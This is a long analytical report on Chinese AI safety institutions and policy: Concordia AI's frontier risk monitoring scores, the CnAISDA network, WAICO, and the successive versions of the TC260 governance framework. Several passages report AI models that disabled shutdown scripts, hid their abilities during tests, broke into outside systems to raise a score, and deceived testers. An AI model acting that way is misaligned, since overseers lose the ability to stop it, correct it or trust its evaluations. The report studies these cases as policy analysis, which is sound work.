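Tse's article in the American magazine *Time*, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, attacked the argument that the United States can neglect safety because China supposedly does. An organisation that makes this case abroad has a reason to emphasise encouraging news from China, but Concordia AI's reporting is less one-sided than the headline. It also told English-speaking readers that CAICT ranked loss of control low and that few Chinese developers publish risk evaluations.

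Concordia AI also brings foreign scientists to a Chinese audience through its forums at the World AI Conference. In 2024 the speakers included Bengio and the heads of leading Chinese laboratories, who discussed research, testing and international cooperation. By 2026 the subjects included open weights and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Concordia AI has joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits based in San Francisco.

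### How the monitoring platform works

Concordia AI built the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform because developers' own assessments are hard to compare and outside tests are usually one-off exercises. The platform follows models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first report, on the third quarter of 2025.

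In each area, a model receives a capability score and a safety score. Capability tests measure what it knows and can do, such as whether it can exploit a software flaw or plan a cloning experiment. Safety tests measure whether it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and gives truthful answers. Concordia AI combines these scores into a risk index, which goes up with capability and down with safety. A weak model that answers every dangerous question may therefore pose less risk than a highly capable one that answers only some.

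In biology, for example, the best version of GPT-5 scored 71.5 on a test of understanding DNA and protein sequences, compared with 79 for human experts. Suppose two models both score 71.5, but one refuses 80% of harmful biological requests and the other only 20%. Out of 100 such requests, the first answers 20 and the second 80, so the second has a higher risk index even though the two are equally capable. Weak safeguards were common. On SOSBench-Bio, one of the tests of refusals, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

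To show the trend, Concordia AI reported the highest index any model had reached so far, which rose in all four areas over the year.

| Risk | Rise in highest index | A related result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | 31% | Best score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biological | 38% | Four models beat experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols |
| Chemical | 17% | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose slightly |
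| Loss of control | 50% | Only four models scored above 80 for honesty |

A running record like this can only rise or stay level, so it cannot show the later improvement in models from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, which became riskier and then less risky in the three misuse areas. The record is useful for assessing the risk from the worst model available, but less useful for judging whether a typical developer is getting more careful.

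The cyber results also show that the index measures more than capability. Besides the rise in the table, the best score on a test of attack knowledge rose from 68.9 to 88.0, and the best score on CyBench, which the Shanghai laboratory also uses, rose from 25 to 40. The average of these three top scores rose by about 47%, while the highest index rose by 31%. Part of the gap may be because different models held the top scores. Safeguards also affect the index, and GPT and Claude models stayed low on it in every area even though they were among the most capable.

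### What the platform has found

Concordia AI found that in 2025 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about as safe. On those figures, risk would rise even if safety training worked equally well on both kinds of model, because reasoning models can do more. The Beijing institute went further and argued that better reasoning often makes models less safe.

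The platform also covers some of the biology missing from the Shanghai laboratory's February 2026 update. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of two models that beat experts on questions about cloning experiments, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, was one of four that beat them at troubleshooting protocols. These written tests don't show that a novice with a chatbot could do the work in a laboratory, where practical skill and equipment also matter.

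Unlike CAICT, Concordia AI names the model families that do badly. It reported a steep rise in biological risk for Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, and a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk for the American model Grok. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 on a test of 31 jailbreak methods.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that by the first quarter of the year, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers can collect harmful requests and train a model to refuse them, and they face bad publicity if it helps a criminal. Training a model to be honest when nobody is checking is harder. The Beijing institute's results are consistent with Concordia AI's findings.

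The loss-of-control results are also the hardest to interpret. Concordia AI uses honesty tests as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But a model can lie in a test without being able to escape human control, and here too, models may recognise that they are being tested.

On 19 July 2026 Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform, and in August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increases in the first report had been between 17% and 50% over a whole year. A real jump in danger is plausible, because GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced two days after the August report, was much better at hacking than its predecessor. But version 2.0 may also have introduced harder tests or a different way of calculating the index. The top model had already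 scored 91.7 on the old test of exploiting flaws, which left little room to measure further progress. To separate the two effects, testers would have to run the 2025 models through version 2.0 and compare them with the new ones.

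## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association for?

When other governments began setting up AI safety institutes, it was unclear which Chinese body those institutes should talk to. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is meant to fill that role. It is a network of eight existing institutions, with a contact address at Tsinghua, and it presents itself as China's equivalent of a safety institute. It does not appear to test models or to have its own staff and money. In July 2026 China launched a much more ambitious body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has a different role and has not replaced CnAISDA so far.

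### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, despite criticism. China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced their own safety institutes there. According to Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study of CnAISDA, the new institutes made some of China's leading AI experts want a Chinese counterpart, so that they could join the new conversations between institutes.

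At BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the prospect of a Chinese AI safety institute. A month later, the Party leadership listed an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" among its goals for the next five years. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", so the leadership may not have had frontier risk in mind. Some observers still took the goal as a sign that China might set up a national institute.

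Several groups then seemed to compete for the role. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, mentions a Shanghai group that launched in July 2024. It dates Beijing-AISI to that September, though other accounts give 2025. Websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi, who now leads Beijing-AISI, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name. Either CnAISDA was already being planned or its founders adopted a name already in circulation.

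At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of governments that did not include China promised to build an international network of safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting as individuals. DigiChina reported three guesses about China's absence: that its bureaucracy was slow, that the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners, or that Chinese officials feared they would announce an institute and then not be invited.

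CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue Lan chaired the event, and more than 60 experts took part, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue said that CnAISDA would help carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China had issued just before the Bletchley summit.

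Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, made perhaps the best case for such a body when he spoke in Paris. He argued that countries can mostly deal with deepfakes and misinformation at home, but that preventing a loss of control depends on coordination between the few countries with the most advanced models. He thought a global network of safety institutes would be key to that coordination. China usually prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, so joining conversations between institutes was a change of approach.

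### Who belongs to it

| Member | What it contributes |
| --- | --- |
| Tsinghua University | The contact address and many of the best-known experts |
| Peking University | Academic research, including on alignment |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | AI research and evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Frontier risk tests |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Andrew Yao's research body in Shanghai, which helped organise the Paris launch |
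| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's research group |
| CAICT | Testing and standards |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Industrial research and support for industry bodies |

CCID is the surprising name on the list. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may be there to represent development interests alongside the many safety specialists.

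The member list does not include Concordia AI, the Shanghai group from 2024, or Beijing-AISI, although Zeng takes part through the Institute of Automation. The new institutes that had looked like contenders for the national title did not get it for themselves.

CnAISDA launched without announcing a director. Its website listed ten experts but not their roles. Fu Ying has been its main public voice, though the website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues studied it.

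### Why a network?

No Chinese official seems to have explained publicly why the country chose a network over a new agency. Singer and colleagues think it let the government avoid choosing among rival institutions. It also allowed China to join international discussions without committing to new safety requirements for its developers. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose author attended events in Paris, described CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. Its author suspected that Chinese institutions lacked unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not decided what it wanted.

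These explanations fit together fairly well. If officials were unwilling to choose between the contenders of 2024, they could let the established institutions share the title with very little downside. Canada and France had set a precedent, so China could still call the result an equivalent.

However, nobody in CnAISDA appears to have the power to direct its members. A foreign institute that proposed a joint test would probably still have to negotiate with the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT, and that member would have to supply the people and computers.

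Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and does no testing of its own. In June 2025, they saw no sign that it had separate staff, research teams or a budget. They put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year (about $68 million) and its full-time staff at more than 100. The comparison is a little unfair because CnAISDA's members employ many researchers of their own, but CnAISDA, unlike the British institute, has no staff whose work it can direct.

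CnAISDA's website was only in English, which supports the view that its audience is foreign. If the association were meant to change how Chinese companies test their models, its website would presumably have had a Chinese version too.

### Safety first in English, development first in Chinese

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety, but the usual English name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may emphasise safety for foreigners, while the Chinese order keeps development as the main concern at home. Balancing development with *anquan* (safety or security) is one of Xi Jinping's core themes, so a Chinese official would find the pairing familiar.

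The translators also translated "network" as "association" and left out "research". They may have wanted to avoid confusion with the international network of safety institutes, which China had not joined.

The difference in names may not mean much. Tsinghua's English report on the Paris launch used "China AI Development and Safety Association" in its headline and "China AI Safety and Development Association" at the end. Fu called it a "Network" in English the same week. Some of the variation may be there only because nobody had settled on a translation.

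### The Paris initiative

At the launch, CnAISDA presented a document with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages:

1. Make the United Nations the central platform for discussing AI governance, with safety institutes leading exchanges about common risks and good practice.
2. Cooperate against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.
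3. Agree on scientific "red lines", give early warning of systems that could cause catastrophic or existential harm, and spend more on safety research.
4. Share more information between research institutions, companies and governments, and develop standards together.
5. Build international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks, and exchange technical tools.
6. Help countries with less AI expertise to govern the technology, for example by building shared platforms for safety testing.

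The third proposal is the closest to the concerns of the British and American institutes. Its English version refers to "early warning thresholds", which are much like the Shanghai laboratory's yellow lines, but the Chinese version mentions only early warning. The difference may be due to loose translation, but it matters because a government that agreed to a threshold would have to measure its companies' models against it.

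The first proposal is more radical than its diplomatic language suggests. CnAISDA wants the world to know about the most advanced AI systems that may exist and be able to stop dangerous ones from spreading and operating. To do this, governments would have to learn about models that companies keep secret. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the open release of powerful models, which Fu defended in Paris that same week.

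The initiative does not assign any of this work to a particular institution or set a date for it. CnAISDA's members did not promise to test any specific model or share any specific result, so it is hard to hold them to the document.

### What has it done since?

CnAISDA's first big event after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* noted that none of the conference's main sessions had focused explicitly on safety before. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao took part, and Yu Xiaohui of CAICT warned that people could misuse advanced AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

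The plenary also partly clarified CnAISDA's relationship with the state. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, China's planning agency, said CnAISDA's founders had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first public confirmation of government support by an official. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the NDRC was the sponsor. Huo's appearance makes that more likely, but he did not say which department was responsible.

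The plenary's most concrete result was an update to the companies' safety commitments. The update added a seventh commitment, under which signatories are to take part in international dialogues and share their experience of assessing risks. This fits CnAISDA's purpose well, but CAICT and the industry alliance run the scheme, and CnAISDA mainly hosted the event where the update was presented.

A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure at the same conference. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao's team presented, as did Xu Jia of the Shanghai laboratory, who described a "Safety Capability Maturity Model",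 presumably a scale for rating how well an organisation or system handles safety.

The July 2026 meeting appears to be CnAISDA's most recent public event. The published summary has almost nothing on critical infrastructure beyond the title, but it has more on how countries could recognise each other's safety standards. If institutes trusted each other's methods, a company might not have to repeat the same test in each country. The 2025 conference's Global AI Governance Action Plan had already proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised tests, but did not name a body to build them. Participants at the meeting also discussed what role safety institutes should play, which suggests that the question was still open 17 months after CnAISDA's launch.

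### Has it become a real institute?

There is little sign that CnAISDA has acquired its own staff or budget. AI Frontiers reported in the second half of 2025 that it still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese website. Later evidence is thinner but consistent with that report. The July 2026 summary, which appeared on the website of a Tsinghua institute, lists the same eight members and describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network". It does not mention a director, secretariat or budget. CnAISDA could have hired a small staff without announcing it, but it would have good reason to tell foreign partners about new resources.

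CnAISDA has not visibly taken on testing either. It says it will "continue to advance research" on evaluating frontier AI, but the work shown in July 2026 came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory.

China was not a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, and there is no public indication that CnAISDA has joined since. The July 2026 summary contains a promise of closer exchanges with institutes around the world but does not mention membership, which CnAISDA would probably have advertised. According to Geopolitechs, some in the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the network as a Western attempt to set the rules for testing without China. They worried that China might respond by building a rival system with its own standards.

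Membership in the network may also be worth less than it seemed in 2024. The United States had pledged $11 million to the network, but $3.8 million of that was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration largely dismantled. CnAISDA's members can already work with foreigners directly. Singapore has tested models with BAAI, and the British institute has contacted Chinese organisations. BAAI is on the American export blacklist, which makes such work harder for Americans.

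### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the July 2025 conference, on the same day CnAISDA held its plenary. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

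Among the first signatories were 12 countries in Asia and 10 in Africa, as well as Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members. The countries named in these reports do not include the United States, Britain or any other founding member of the safety institutes' network.

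WAICO is still being set up. China's legislature approved the agreement in early November 2026, making China the first country to ratify it. The foreign ministry said the next step was to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). China has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

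Safety is part of WAICO's mandate, at least on paper. Under the agreement, WAICO should help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its objectives include wider access to AI technology and the promotion of safe and ethical AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. The July 2026 conference also issued an action plan that lists cooperation on safety governance as one of eight main actions, according to People's Daily Online's *从守安善用到全球普惠，这是中国AI的"操作系统"* (2026). But WAICO has announced no laboratory, testing programme or procedure for dealing with a dangerous model, so a member government could reasonably join for the training and never discuss loss of control.

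### Will WAICO replace CnAISDA?

One would naturally expect WAICO to become China's main channel for international engagement on AI safety. It has a treaty, a headquarters and the personal backing of Xi Jinping, who announced its creation at the conference, whereas CnAISDA has a contact address at a university.

| | CnAISDA | WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Eight Chinese institutions | 38 countries |
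| Foundation | Existing bodies, with government support | Agreement between governments |
| Main purpose | Contact with foreign safety institutes | AI cooperation, especially with developing countries |
| Testing of models | None of its own | No announced role |
| Status in late 2026 | Active, with few public events | Still being set up |

The evidence so far does not support the prediction. Two days after the WAICO signing, CnAISDA held its closed meeting in the same city, with American and British participants, and still described itself as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes. WAICO can't easily take over that role because China is only one of its members, though the dominant one for now, and the countries with the most experienced safety institutes have not joined.

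CnAISDA and WAICO overlap most on help for developing countries, the sixth proposal in CnAISDA's Paris initiative. WAICO has far more political weight in this area and will probably take the lead. Neither body is essential for talks with the American government, because China has a separate official channel for those.

China seems to want more than one channel for international engagement on AI. In September 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted WAICO to the Security Council as the world's first intergovernmental AI organisation, but also called for the UN to remain the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). A programme by Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, treated it as an open question whether China and the United States could work together through WAICO.

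WAICO is only a few months old, so this could change. If WAICO hired technical staff to test models, or if countries with leading safety institutes joined, CnAISDA would have much less to offer. The same Chinese experts might then move their international work to Shanghai.

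## Do these experts change Chinese government policy?

CnAISDA exists to engage with foreigners, but its members would matter more if they could change China's domestic policy. Ideas that they and their colleagues promote appear in Chinese state documents, and the passages on loss of control and open models have become more detailed since 2024. Few of these passages are binding, and the public record rarely shows who wrote them. Experts have probably helped shape the government's list of risks, but there is much less evidence that they have changed a decision about what a company may build or release.

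### "Always under human control"

The longest trail of evidence starts with the ethical norms that Xue Lan's committee published in 2021. Under these norms, people should be able to halt an AI system at any time, and AI should always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). China used the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu made the same demand at the United Nations in September 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Xi Jinping repeated it in his speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026 (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*). Two months later, the phrase appeared in version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework.

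Wording that a professor's committee published in 2021 reached the head of the Party. This is some evidence of expert influence, but the committee worked for a ministry, and officials may have asked for that wording. European Union guidelines had already called for human oversight of AI in 2019. The phrase also imposes no obligations until someone decides what counts as control, who has to prove it and what happens to a model that fails.

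The concern with ethics has since led to binding rules. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies required universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. An earlier draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this condition, according to AI Safety in China. However, reviewing a proposed project can't show what a finished model can do.

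### Instructions from the leadership

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system." A month later, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), explained what this meant for his agency. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and wanted to prevent misuse in the form of fake information, intellectual property infringement and leaks of personal information. He did not mention losing control of AI, so his explanation is not evidence that experts had persuaded the leadership to worry about it.

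In February 2025 the government added AI to the risks that officials should monitor under the National Emergency Response Plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later Xi told a Politburo study session that AI belonged under public security, along with natural disasters and the safety of food and drugs. Concordia AI saw this as a step towards more concrete measures.

In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. An outside specialist usually lectures at these sessions, and Zheng Nanning, a computer vision researcher from Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave this lecture. Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Lecturing to the Politburo is about the best access a Chinese academic can get, but Zheng does not come from any of the bodies that specialise in frontier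 risk. The official report summarised Xi's remarks, not the lecture, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

Lower-level officials adopted Xi's language. That September, the standards committee TC260 published guidelines for AI emergencies, with four levels of severity and instructions for companies to report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and cyber attacks, but not loss of control or help with making weapons. Version 3.0 of the Framework repeats Xi's trio of monitoring, warning and response almost word for word. Its preface also adopts his July 2026 call for risk awareness and secure, controllable AI.

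It is difficult to trace a state text back to an expert paper because people who draft documents for a Chinese regulator have good reason to quote Xi, whether or not they have read Xue or Andrew Yao. Experts may have influenced Xi's speech instead, but outsiders know even less about who writes his speeches than about who writes standards.

### Three versions of the Framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best test case because a new version has appeared every September since 2024, covering much the same subjects each time. TC260 presented *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. Geopolitechs compared version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

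| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | A future possibility | People keep the final decision; emergency "circuit breakers" | Models already resist shutdown and deceive testers |
| Biological misuse | AI could make weapons easier to develop | AI could spread weapons knowledge; keep it out of training data | Not among the new dangers named in the preface |
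| Cyber misuse | One misuse among many | One misuse among many | A separate section, including attacks that agents start themselves |
| Open-weight models | Little discussion | Criminals could train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
| Who organised the drafting | TC260 | CNCERT, the cybersecurity emergency team | TC260, with two bodies close to the CAC |

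The treatment of loss of control has changed most. In 2024 the drafters described a future AI that might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A year later they proposed remedies, such as a one-click way to stop a system in an extreme situation. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0 (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

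By 2026, TC260 had incidents to cite, and a box in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script to go on working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke into real outside systems to get a better score. The preface adds a warning about recursive self-improvement and raises the question of whether AI might develop faster than people can foresee or manage. The framework also calls for countries to study common rules for catastrophic risks.

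Version 2.0 was already fairly specific about biological weapons. It warned that terrorists could use models that look up outside documents to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It called for developers to exclude sensitive material from training data, which is one of the more promising safeguards for open models. The preface to version 3.0 emphasizes cyber attacks, which AI can now automate on a large scale. A later section covers agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

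The advice on open models started out weak. Sheehan and Singer called version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but found its remedy, a stronger assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others, unsatisfying. Version 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot update every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders struggle to audit them, so it includes points from both sides of the argument between Yoshua Bengio and Fu Ying in Paris.

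Version 3.0 also lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models, according to an interview by the state broadcaster CCTV in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). These prohibitions put more of the burden on users than on the company that releases the weights.

### Who wrote it?

Many experts took part in drafting the framework, at least for version 2.0. CNCERT organised the drafting, and the acknowledgements name influential technical bodies close to the government, leading laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory then explained the new version on the CAC's website. The regulator evidently trusted him to present the document, but that doesn't mean he helped write it.

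新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement of version 3.0, names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the contributors, but mentions research institutes and companies only as groups. With so many contributors, an outsider can't tell whether a safety laboratory wrote the passage on deceptive models or only corrected one on computer chips.

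TC260's method of grading risks is evidence against the laboratories' influence on policy. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework, with its yellow and red lines, two months before TC260 released version 2.0 of its own. TC260 instead graded risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, and it kept these criteria in version 3.0. Two months may have been too short for TC260 to adopt the laboratory's method in 2025, but it had another year before version 3.0.

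### What happens on the way to a standard

No version of the Framework is law. In the CCTV interview, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described version 3.0 as guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick when they supervise a company. A developer who ignores it breaks no rule but may have to explain why to regulators. Wen also expects companies that follow it to gain their customers' trust.

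The Framework matters more as a source of technical standards, some of which do bind companies. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for 24 existing and future standards, including planned work on loss of control, alignment and safety testing. But standards on labelling AI-generated content were among the first to take effect. China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, dealt with current harms, as their drafts had, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. The emergency guidelines of September 2025 followed the same pattern.

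Frontier risks thus tend to drop out as a document gets closer to enforcement. This may be partly because an inspector can check whether a video carries a label, but there is no agreed test yet for whether a model would resist shutdown. It is also politically easier to list a risk than to make Alibaba or DeepSeek pay to test for it.

TC260's AI safety working group, WG9, may change this. Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai help lead it, and Concordia AI has joined. All three have a formal role in writing standards, which is better evidence of influence than an invitation to advise a ministry.

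The group is large, however, so an ordinary member may have little say. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended its meeting in Shanghai in May 2026, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The chair can do more to set the agenda, but most of the companies that would have to follow the standards presumably want a say too.

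TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight standards. The committee wants to complete six of the standards within two years, probably starting with a general security framework. The report mainly covers practical problems such as data leaks and agents that use tools without permission, but it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Standards on these points could make loss of control less likely even if their drafters never used the term.

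### Three explanations for the same words

State texts and expert papers may resemble each other because experts persuaded officials, because officials reached the same concerns independently, or because drafters borrowed from foreign documents, and we would expect to see different evidence in each case.

| Explanation | What would support it | What has appeared so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert influence | A distinctive proposal enters a draft after its author joins the drafting | Experts lead WG9, but nobody has publicly traced a passage to one of them |
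| Officials' own concerns | Policy changes after an incident, and security bodies act without prompting | New cyber passages and warnings followed advances in AI hacking |
| Imitation | Wording or examples follow a foreign text, with little action afterwards | Version 3.0 uses examples that resemble American cases |

Officials' own concerns best explain the changes of 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* linked Beijing's new attention with the hacking ability of leading models. A small team in California had just said it had used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of WeChat accounts. Much of China depends on the messaging app, so security officials would not need experts to explain the threat.

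The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called in September for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The CAC's warning about loss of control and biological risks came around the same time, shortly before version 3.0. Concern about hacking does not explain why the warning included biological risks, so experts or foreign reports may have influenced that part more.

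Officials also have their own experts. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, argued in December 2024 that China could not develop AI first and govern it later. They recommended action against the use of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A colleague, Li Yan, later warned about loss of control over AI while sharply criticising the United States. If the leadership learned about frontier risk from people like these, experts would have real influence, but they would come from a different community than the experts foreigners meet through CnAISDA.

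Version 3.0 also shows clear signs of borrowing. Its shutdown case resembles an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group that reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model had tampered with a script meant to turn it off. The case of a model breaking into an outside system to improve its score resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. The Shanghai laboratory's work on self-replication would have fit in the same box, but the drafters did not use it there.

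Still, the Framework seems to be more than a display for foreigners. TC260 publishes an official English version alongside the Chinese one, but Sheehan and Singer point out that version 2.0 came out at a domestic cybersecurity event the week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. Ten days after the release, TC260 began looking for organisations to draft a standard on grading risks, a step the government would not need if it only wanted to impress foreign readers.

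Chinese specialists can also influence policy through borrowing if they choose what to borrow. After version 1.0 came out, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a state laboratory in Beijing, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns". Writing in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body, they quoted Geoffrey Hinton and a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their commentary explained a text that already existed, so it can't have shaped that text, but similar people may have introduced the same foreign sources during drafting.

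Settling whether these experts change policy would require successive drafts of a standard, the comments each organisation submitted, or an account by an official who had changed his mind. A rule that the drafters' employers disliked would be even better evidence. Historians can count the nuclear tests that China's weapons scientists obtained before the test ban, but the AI experts have no comparable record of the state acting at their request and against another powerful interest.

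### Laws, exports and growth

Legal scholars have tried hardest to change policy but have achieved the least. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote a model AI law of around 30 pages. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law". It would ban certain uses, such as manipulating minors, and put extra duties on high-risk ones, while leaving the details to later rules. More expert drafts were circulating that October.

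The legislature has adopted none of the experts' draft AI laws. In March 2025 it promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. In the month the Nanjing draft came out, two articles in state media argued that a unified AI law would be premature and too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. The articles may have reflected only some officials' views, but the government has acted as though it agreed.

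The scholars do not always want tighter rules. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the writing of the first two model laws, published an article in *Science* with colleagues from industry, including one from DeepSeek. They approved of China's exemptions for AI research and for releasing open models, but suggested more caution with frontier models because of "extreme risks" from misuse. Their advice, if adopted, would change little for most developers.

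In October 2025, China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. Experts who had campaigned for oversight could count the article as a success, although it is in a chapter on support and promotion and creates no new duties for developers.

The state can move faster when it wants to protect its technology. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not API access, where customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers. The proposal was part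 of a wider revision of the export catalogue, which also covered biomedicine and solar power. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described it as routine and not directed at any particular country.

A safety expert might welcome the exception for APIs, since developers can monitor their own servers for misuse. But an export control does not address the use of dangerous models inside China. Concordia AI also said the measures did not mean the end of open weights. Competition with the United States is enough to explain the proposal, even if safety researchers had no influence on it.

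Growth still comes first in Chinese AI policy. Version 3.0 of the Framework calls for equal weight on development and safety, but then names innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务). It also calls for regulators to tolerate mistakes and let companies test new products in supervised "sandboxes". Xi's July 2026 speech likewise combined the demand for human control with support for open-source AI. Schaefer, the head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, argued in *Trivium China Weekly Recap* that Beijing's tighter rules and willingness to slow model releases are connected to its view of the AI race as a decade-long contest. On that reading, officials have strategic reasons of their own to accept some caution.

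### The missing test

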